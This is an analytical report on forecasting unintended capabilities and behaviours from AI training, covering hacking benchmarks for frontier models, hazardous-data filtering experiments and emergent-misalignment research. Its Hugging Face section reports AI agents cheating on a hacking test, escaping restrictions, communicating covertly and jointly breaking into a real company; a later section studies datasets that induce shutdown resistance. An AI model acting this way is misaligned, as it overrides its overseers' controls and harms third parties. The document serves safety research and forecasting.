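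Specialists have made similar errors. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI models gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most of the experts expected the abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but o3 could already match the virologists. No method of extrapolation would have corrected this error, because the experts had misjudged existing models.

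## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking ability from general training

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, but gave access only to selected organisations for defensive security work, largely because the model was so good at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and call the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". If they are right, a leading model gained a dangerous capability as a side effect of other training. Test scores are available for both the model and its predecessor.

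### How much the scores rose

Hacking requires at least two skills: finding a security flaw and writing an exploit for it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never succeeded at writing exploits on its own.

The table compares the two models. The Firefox result comes from Carlini and colleagues, and the CyberGym result from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, two tests that outside researchers published after the model's announcement. The last row comes from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute.

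| Test | Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | Working exploits for known flaws in the browser | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym | Flaws exploited, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench | Flaws exploited to the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced from a description, out of 1,507 | 67% | 83% |
| Network simulation | Average number of steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

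Mythos Preview also solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, in each of ten trials. A perfect score can't show how far the model's ability exceeds the test, and Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about leading models.

The Firefox result is less impressive than it looks because almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. Across two versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited one. ExploitGym is better evidence of breadth because it counts different flaws. The increase on ExploitGym was still tenfold, although the testers had switched off some standard protections.

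The Firefox test also shows that a low score can understate a model's ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better after testers removed the two most useful flaws. Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised these flaws as promising and spent its attempts on them, but could not turn them into working exploits.

Tests on known flaws have another weakness, since a model may reproduce a solution from its training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore also asked Mythos Preview to look for flaws that nobody had reported. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases, which memorization alone is unlikely to explain.

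The network simulation covers an entire attack on a company, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. But the simulated company had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Scores also kept rising with the amount of computation, up to the limit that the institute allowed, so a comparison between models holds only for a given computation limit.

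In all these tests, people told the model to attack, so the scores measure its capability and are only weak evidence of how often it would attack a system unasked.

### Did Anthropic train the model to hack?

Carlini and colleagues argue that the improvements that help a model repair flaws also help it exploit them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 was already good at repairing flaws while it almost always failed to exploit them. An exploit also usually takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin it. In the earlier ten-step example, increasing the chance of success at each step from 70 to 95 percent raises the chance of completing the task from 3 to 60 percent. General improvement could therefore produce a sudden rise in exploit scores without any practice at hacking.

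Direct training on exploits could produce the same rise, however, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what was in the training data. Anthropic describes the data only as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Public text includes a lot of security research, and the private datasets may include tasks that reward a model for finding or repairing flaws. "Not explicitly trained" could describe a model that had practised many such tasks, as long as none asked for an exploit.

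Anthropic also attributes much of the model's general improvement to specific advances by its human researchers. It gave external reviewers more detail about these advances but considers them too sensitive to publish. The public therefore doesn't know which changes in training made Mythos Preview better than Opus 4.6, let alone which of them improved its hacking.

In *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, Breunig (2026) argues that hacking ability doesn't simply emerge, because AI companies "deliberately cultivated" the underlying traits, such as persistence, computer use and coordination with other agents. One OpenAI job advertisement describes the team's goal as persistent, proactive intelligence that can operate computers and collaborate with other agents. The article is about an attack by OpenAI's models, and its evidence on Anthropic comes from announcements of earlier Claude models, so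 it supports a claim about the industry more than one about Mythos Preview.

The two accounts are compatible, because hacking can be a side effect of training that deliberately improved most of the skills it requires. Anthropic's own list includes autonomy, which overlaps heavily with persistence and computer use. Breunig's argument is evidence that the side effect was foreseeable, but it does not show that Anthropic intended it.

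The matrix equation also shows why a forecaster might underestimate a side effect like this. Suppose training on code, on persistence and on computer use each adds 0.3 units to a model's hacking skill. A forecaster who considered only the code training would predict a gain of 0.3, but the total would be 0.9.

Other models provide mixed evidence. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) quotes ExploitGym results in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. This similar rise at OpenAI fits the view that hacking improves along with general ability, though both companies could have trained on security tasks. But Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6, which suggests that hacking skill does not improve with every new model, although refusals could also explain the lower score.

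Anthropic could investigate the question with copies of the model saved during training. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. In the AI Security Institute's first tests, the model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial network, but the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts. Anthropic could see whether hacking improved along with coding and reasoning or by itself if it compared the two versions on all three skills and checked what training took place in between. It has not published such a comparison.

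On the public evidence, Anthropic's account is plausible, and only Anthropic can check it.

### Did hacking improve more than general ability?

General ability also rose faster than expected with Mythos Preview. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the researchers took the period to start. The estimate is rough because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure such a strong model precisely.

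On Epoch AI's separate index for hacking, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

No published analysis appears to compare the two jumps on one scale, but a rough conversion is possible. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* dates Opus 4.6's release to February 2026, about two months before Mythos Preview. If general ability rose r times as fast as before during those two months, it ended 2(r − 1) months ahead of the old trend. That lead is 1.7 months for Anthropic's lowest ratio and 6.6 months for its highest.

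The best estimate for hacking, seven months, is above this range, but its confidence interval overlaps most of the range. Hacking therefore probably improved more than general ability, though the two may have improved by a similar amount. The conversion is also crude, because Anthropic's range covers three different starting points, only one of which is likely to be the release of Opus 4.6, and its trend includes only Anthropic models.

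Individual tests show more clearly where hacking improved more than other skills. As with threshold traits in animals, we can treat each score as the share of a normal distribution that lies beyond a threshold, and calculate how far the distribution moved. The table gives this shift for three tests, including one that required the models to write a new compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

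| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a compiler | 65.8% | 77.2% | 0.34 |
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% | 0.51 |
| Writing exploits (ExploitGym) | 1.7% | 17.5% | 1.19 |

Epoch AI uses a later score of 74 percent for Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, which reduces that shift to 0.31. Reproducing known flaws therefore improved about as much as compiler writing, or somewhat more, while exploit writing improved more than three times as much as compiler writing. A standard deviation may not represent the same amount of skill on each test, and a single programming test is weak evidence for a comparison. Still, the mismatch between units would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

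Epoch AI's other evidence also suggests that Mythos Preview improved more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 organisations in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. When the maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, tried Mythos Preview, it found only one minor flaw. A forecaster who treats hacking as a single skill could therefore underestimate the rise in exploit writing and overestimate the rise in finding flaws.

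### What forecasters could have known beforehand

Anyone following hacking scores before April 2026 could have predicted that they would rise. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. IAPS also describes a notable jump with Opus 4.6.

The size and timing were much harder to predict. According to Epoch AI's trend, models should have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. Epoch AI published the index in June, so this forecast was not available in advance. Two of the tests that contributed most to the measured jump, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, also came out after the model's announcement. Cheng and colleagues say that no public exploit test available in April was hard enough to measure what the model could do.

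Anthropic had an internal test that gave partial credit. It ran its models once on each of about 7,000 parts of widely used programs and graded the worst failure they caused on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 only once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 ten times. One success provides very little information about a trend, because a model that succeeds once in 7,000 attempts could plausibly have an expected number of successes anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6.

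A test on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer digital money, had more usable data. It measures how much money a model can steal in a simulation. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, this amount doubled every 1.1 months, and for Anthropic's later models it doubled every 0.7 months. Over six months, the old rate implies a 44-fold increase and the new rate a 380-fold one, so a forecaster who expected exponential growth at the old rate would have guessed too low by a factor of nearly nine. However, the updated test included only 12 contracts, so one valuable contract can greatly change the total.

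The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview does not break the trend once its greater size and the time elapsed are taken into account. On this view, the real break was that developers could increase model size again. Anthropic would then have had a better chance than outsiders of forecasting the jump, because it knew the model's size.

Anthropic noticed signs of very strong general ability during training. It held a 24-hour internal review for misaligned behaviour before giving its staff wide access to an early version on February 24. Anthropic describes the leap in hacking ability as something it found in testing, and it does not appear to have published any forecast of the exploit scores from before training.

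In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This statement concerned only Opus 4.6, so the arrival of Mythos Preview a month later does not make it a failed forecast. Anthropic's staff had already been using the new model for weeks.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype not intended for release, and it was running without the usual safeguards against hacking.

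Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the exact details of the attack would have been hard to predict but that the models' ability to carry out such an attack was no surprise. The AI Security Institute had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, could consistently take over a simulated company network. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, had found that the same model could discover new flaws in widely used software.

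Epoch AI published this assessment a day after OpenAI disclosed its role, when the relevant evidence was easier to pick out because the outcome was known. But at least one public warning came beforehand. On June 22, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that powerful AI models could be used for attacks within months, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The warning was vague, but correct about the capability and roughly correct about the timing.

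The models' behaviour surprised even specialists. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) describes joining the independent investigation assuming that only a few agents had escaped their restrictions. The investigators discovered that 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. Benchmarks in which one agent is told to break into a system can't predict what hundreds of agents will do when nobody has told them to attack.

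Training may have affected capability and behaviour together. According to Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, OpenAI had been training a model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible. Breunig quotes OpenAI's observation that earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, while its new model often kept looking for a way round it.

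Such training can make a model more likely to attempt an attack and more likely to succeed when it does. If attempts become twice as common and each is ten times as likely to succeed, successful attacks become 20 times as common. A forecaster who looked only at hacking scores would predict a tenfold increase.

OpenAI also had more direct warnings. The company acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing before release, so the problem was not limited to one company's training.

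### GPT-6 Astra and the trend through December

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was again much better at hacking. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High on its risk scale. To reach the next level, Critical, a model must be able to write working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI decided in September that Astra was its first model to reach Critical.

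Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on new and existing tests. FrontierCyber tests whether models can attack real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether they can carry out attacks from start to finish.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
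| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's nearly equal scores on the easy, medium and hard tasks did not predict equal gains from a better model. The easy score rose by 49 percentage points and the medium score by only 15. On CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview had scored 29.2 percent and its successor, Mythos 5, had scored 36.7 percent. Astra scored far above the previous best of these models.

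The AI Security Institute had meanwhile built Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of completed runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computation.

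Faisal also reports that experts had spent five months building Zero Energy and that the institute expected it to remain unsolved for some time. Some of the people best placed to forecast hacking ability had therefore underestimated it again. Their previous results were little help in forecasting, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero, could have been close to success or very far from it.

A jump from 0% to 100% success also makes the improvement look more abrupt than it was. On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra's gains over the same older model were large but uneven, and it still solved none of the elite tasks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that Zero Energy had no security team watching, that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start.

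These later gains are less clearly side effects than Mythos Preview's were. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had programmes that gave approved users access to their models' hacking skills, so they had a reason to improve those skills deliberately. The trend through 2026 may therefore combine direct and correlated responses. A forecaster could extend the trend to the next model without separating the two, but could not use it to predict how much training on ordinary code would improve hacking.

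### Weaknesses in cryptography

Mathematical skill may also have had a dangerous side effect, the ability to find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

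Finding such weaknesses takes advanced mathematics, so the ability could be a side effect of training the model to solve mathematical problems. This is uncertain because Anthropic describes the training data only in general terms, without saying whether the model was also trained on cryptography. The researchers' expertise may also have contributed to the discoveries.

The case also shows how a forecaster can miss a skill while tracking many related ones. None of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's hacking index measures the ability to find new weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, so even complete data on how those benchmarks vary together would not have covered that skill.

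## Filtering out hazardous data: can an unwanted skill be separated from the wanted ones?

A developer can test where a skill comes from by training a model without the material about it. The skill should disappear if it came only from that material, but mostly remain if it came from general ability. Anthropic does not appear to have published such a test for Claude Mythos Preview, but the Chinese company Moonshot ran one on the hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Other researchers have run similar tests on biology and medicine, with very different results.

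### Hacking: Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and train it further. According to the launch post on Moonshot's Kimi website, it is a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more RL, covering hundreds of kinds of task. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as the amount of RL grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in mid-training (a late stage of pretraining that uses more specialised data) and to a set of security tasks in the RL stage.

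For the public release, Moonshot removed the security-related data from both stages but kept the general coding tasks. It then measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and keeps the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code.

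| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without it (the released model) | 81.0% |

The 90.5 percent is therefore the score of an internal version of the same model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the older K3 scored far lower. The internal version scored 57.2 points higher than K3 and the released model 47.7 points higher, so 83 percent of the gain remained after the removal. But percentage points understate changes near the top of a test. On the threshold scale from the earlier sections, the gains are 1.74 and 1.31 standard deviations, so 75 percent remained.

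Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose and that it picked up the skill from broad coding data. That conclusion is too strong for the internal version, which had practised on security tasks. It fits the released model better, although the filter may have missed some security material. RL on ordinary code could also have drawn out security knowledge that K3 already had. K3 scored 32 percent on a different test, ExploitBench, in an evaluation published by the US standards agency NIST, so it could already write some exploits. Despite these reservations, the 47.7 points are the best available measurement of how much hacking ability rises when a developer trains a leading model on nearly everything except hacking.

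The removal achieved Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scores 85.7 percent on the same test. The released model does not beat that score, though the internal version would have.

The removal's effect on ordinary programming ability is unclear, because the with-and-without comparison that Maier describes covers only exploits. The released model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, so any loss was small enough to leave it among the best models.

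Without such a comparison, a low hacking score is hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on ExploitGym than Opus 4.6, which could be due to a deliberate reduction in hacking skill, refusals, or an unrelated change in training. Anthropic does not appear to have published exploit scores for versions of Opus 4.7 with and without a selective reduction, so the model can't serve as a second test.

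### Biology and medicine

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough experiment on biology. The researchers trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text, and for the others they removed documents that might teach hazardous biology.

Their strong filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that another language model had extracted from papers on hazardous topics. It removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was about 8 percent of the pretraining documents and 9 percent of those in the final stage. A weaker version filtered the pretraining documents the same way, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept many of them.

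The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. They used one version in which the prompt listed four possible answers and another in which it contained only the question. For the, second version, they checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25 percent on the first three tests in the table.

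| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, answers shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

After strong filtering, the model showed no measurable hazardous knowledge when the answer choices were hidden, but it kept 58 percent of its advantage over guessing when they were shown. Some of that remaining advantage is probably test-taking skill, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but subtler clues may have remained.

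They also checked whether too little training on exam-style questions explained the filtered model's lower score. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the hazardous-biology score by about two points in both the unfiltered model and a filtered one, so the gap stayed almost the same.

In one test, the filter caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were harmless, so it probably removed a good deal of ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues found no net loss in skills outside biology, but that finding doesn't show how much a filter harms skills in the subjects closest to its target.

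In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge but keep biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used a classifier to find the medical tokens, then either hid those tokens from the model or stopped it from learning to predict them.

Hiding the tokens worked best. It left the largest model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Discarding whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no effect on other subjects.

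### How long the gap lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to train the missing skill back in. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their filtered models on papers about hazardous biology. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps (about 300 million tokens), whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

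O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the attack was small in absolute terms. It used less than 0.1 percent as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer. The researchers think getting good training data would be harder. The benchmark's creators spent more than $200,000 on its questions and datasets, which cover only fairly harmless substitutes for the most dangerous knowledge.

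Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with unlearning, in which developers try to erase a skill from a finished model. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, their largest models needed 13 times as many training tokens after token removal as after a leading unlearning method. This advantage grew with model size.

We can't tell from these results how long Moonshot's reduction will last. Kimi K3.1 Pro still solves 81 percent of the exploit tasks, so an attacker would start with a model that already has most of the skill.

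### The breeder's version: a restricted selection index

A developer who filters data stops training directly on the unwanted skill. Breeders can go further and select against an unwanted side effect. In 1959, Kempthorne and Nordskog published the restricted selection index, a method of scoring animals so that selection improves some traits while holding others constant.

The invented flock from the worked example, in which X is body weight and Y is weekly feed, can illustrate the difference. Feed changes by

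ΔY = 30β_X + 25β_Y

Suppose a breeder selects directly for both traits, with β_X and β_Y equal. Feed then rises by 55 for each unit of β_X. If the breeder stops selecting for feed, β_Y becomes zero, but feed still rises by 30 per unit. Filtering likewise removes the direct response and leaves the correlated one.

To hold feed constant, the breeder has to select against it, with β_Y = −1.2β_X. In practice, the breeder scores each bird by its weight minus 1.2 times its feed, and keeps the birds with the highest scores. As in the worked example, this costs a quarter of the response in weight, which falls from 144 to 108 for each unit of β_X. In general,

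ΔX = G_XX (1 − r²) β_X

where r is the genetic correlation between the traits. At r = 0.5, as here, 75 percent of the response remains. At r = 0.9, only 19 percent does.

The formula makes the comparison with equally strong direct selection on weight. A breeder who keeps the top fifth of the birds in both cases loses slightly less weight gain than the formula predicts. If the phenotypic correlation is 0.4, the scores have a standard deviation of 18.76 grams, so weight rises by 1.4 × 108 / 18.76 = 8.06 grams. That is 20 percent below the 10.08 grams from selecting on weight alone.

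*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) describes the AI method that comes closest to selecting against a trait, although no published study appears to connect the two. While pretraining a model on filtered text, Glarou and Jaggi inserted steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning data to match an unfiltered model on medical text as one trained with filtering alone. There was a trade-off between suppressing medical text prediction and performing well on the text they wanted the model to learn, but it became more favourable in larger models.

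### Does separation cost as much in AI models?

For biology, the measured loss in general ability is far smaller than benchmark correlations would suggest. If Ren and colleagues' correlation of 0.875 between general ability and hazardous biology knowledge were a genetic correlation, holding that knowledge constant would remove r², or 77 percent, of the gain in general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues' scores allow a rough check. A model that had learned nothing would score about 25 percent on each test, so the unfiltered model gained 19.9 points in general knowledge. The model with the strong filter gained 18.2 points, or 9 percent less, which would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.3. It showed no measurable knowledge of hazardous biology when the answers were hidden. The weaker filter reduced the gain by only 0.5 percent but left a little hazardous knowledge. The average of the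 four general tests rose with the weaker filter, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

The two studies use different general measures, but that difference is hardly enough to explain the gap between 77 percent and 9 percent. Hazardous and ordinary knowledge seem to rise together across models mainly because larger models learn more of whatever is in their training data. If developers remove one subject from that data, models can still improve at the others.

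How much wanted skill a model loses to filtering also depends on how precisely a developer can identify the unwanted material. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they removed between 3 and 50 percent. For the same loss of medical skill, filtering individual tokens harmed biology skill less than filtering whole documents. Part of the harm from document filtering therefore came from discarding useful text along with the medical text. A breeder can't reduce the harm this way, because an animal passes on its genes for weight and feed together.

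Developers can also try to reduce the overlap between skills. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a technique that confines knowledge of a hazardous subject to a small set of parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters before release, or keep a second, complete model for trusted users. In the matrix equation, filtering changes β, while this technique aims to shrink an off-diagonal entry of the table.

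There is no comparable figure for hacking, because Moonshot did not hold that skill constant. Hacking skill rose by 48 points even without the security data. To keep it at K3's level, Moonshot would have had to train against hacking or give up some of the general training, and nobody appears to have measured how much either would reduce programming ability.

### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

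O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise scientific knowledge because a model learns it from a small subset of documents. For example, a model can't work out the result of a particular virus experiment from general reasoning, so it has to guess if its training data didn't cover the experiment.

*Bergson* (2026) provides some support for this. The researchers fine-tuned a filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on text about hazardous biology and estimated how much each token contributed to its test performance. Retraining without the most influential 10 percent of tokens raised the loss by 0.062, while retraining without a random 10 percent raised it by only 0.003, so the relevant knowledge was heavily concentrated in part of the text.

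Writing an exploit also takes specialised knowledge, but much of the work is reading unfamiliar code, finding errors and keeping track of many steps. Ordinary programming tasks train these skills, and people who defend software need them too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit skills so closely tied to useful ones. Moonshot's result suggests that removing security data from the later stages of training is not enough.

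However, the tests exaggerate the contrast. Moonshot's exploit test gives the model the source code and a hint, while the biology scores above come from closed-book tests. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well, and so did the unfiltered one. Filtering had removed the facts but left the ability to use them. A model that can search the internet may therefore recover much of the knowledge that filtering removed.

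Even facts can get through a filter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about hazardous biology to the training data, expecting it to suppress the model's knowledge further. Instead, it often raised the test scores, perhaps because it taught the model the vocabulary and helped it exploit clues in the questions.

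The experiments differ in other ways too. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the beginning of training, while Moonshot started from an already pretrained model about 400 times as large. To find out whether facts are easier to remove than skills, an experimenter would have to filter security text and hazardous biology from the same pretraining data, then test the resulting models with both closed-book questions and practical tasks in each subject.

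Filtering appears to work less reliably on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it complied more often when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers. They suspect that tendencies such as trying to comply with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge, so removing particular documents doesn't prevent them.

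## Fine-tuning data with unexpected effects on behaviour

The cases in this section concern models' tendencies rather than their capabilities, but they provide the largest direct tests of forecasting side effects from training data. Researchers have fine-tuned models on thousands of datasets, measured the side effects and checked whether people or AI models could predict them by reading the data.

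### Known cases

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on programming answers containing unrequested security flaws. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated subjects. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow fault causes bad behaviour far outside the subject of the training data.

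*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the same flawed code appeared as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone had not caused it. A forecaster who examined only the code would have expected the same result from both datasets.

The effect also varies between models and tests. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to prompts designed to provoke them. Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the rate from 40.8 to 45.4 percent, but fine-tuning on secure code raised it more, to 47.9 percent.

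Other datasets changed the character that a model adopts. Betley and colleagues found that training on outdated bird names made a model respond as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Owain Evans, a co-author of both experiments, discussed another case in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. The model was trained on harmless-looking preferences, such as a favourite soup or composer, that matched Adolf Hitler's. It then began to identify as Hitler, although the data would have passed a thorough safety audit.

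*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills and discovered after release that the dataset had made the model less honest. Anthropic used this finding to improve the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

### An automated search for side effects

Researchers knew of only a few dozen cases, most of which they had built by hand or found by accident. Ye and colleagues automated the search. They looked for datasets that resembled ordinary training data but made a model more likely to show a chosen behaviour, an effect that someone reading the data would not expect.

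They chose eight behaviours:

- encouraging self-harm
- encouraging drunk driving
- threatening the user
- resisting being shut down
- acting like someone from the nineteenth century
- becoming distressed when criticised
- recommending academic careers
- siding with a more advanced civilisation against humanity

Each dataset contained about 150 questions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on each dataset and gave it 75 to 96 test prompts for the chosen behaviour. Another AI model scored every response from 0 to 1. A dataset counted only if the average score was above the 95 percent confidence interval for the model before fine-tuning.

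The main search method is an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 200 written descriptions of possible datasets, and a language model writes datasets from each one. The program scores each description on how innocent its datasets look and how strongly they cause the behaviour. In each generation, it keeps the highest-scoring descriptions and fills the remaining places with altered copies of good ones. The search ran for 40 generations per behaviour and fine-tuned models on about 190,000 datasets in total.

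At first, the language model rewrote the descriptions freely, and the correlation between a parent's fitness and its offspring's was only 0.03, so selecting fitter parents could do little to improve the next generation. Limiting the model to small edits raised the correlation to 0.24, and two further restrictions raised it to 0.36.

Ye and colleagues also used three other methods:

- They used RL to train a model to rewrite ordinary answers so that training on them would encourage the behaviour.
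- They told a model to adopt the behaviour while answering ordinary questions, then removed every answer that hinted at it.
- They searched an existing dataset for answers that a model with the behaviour would be especially likely to write.

The RL method shows how optimising a proxy can go wrong. Its reward was based on how much fine-tuning raised the model's probability of giving sample answers that showed the behaviour. This measure rose throughout training, but the behaviour itself peaked and then declined. For recommending academic careers, the behaviour score fell from 0.163 at its peak to 0.077 at the end. The researchers therefore used an earlier version of the rewriting model.

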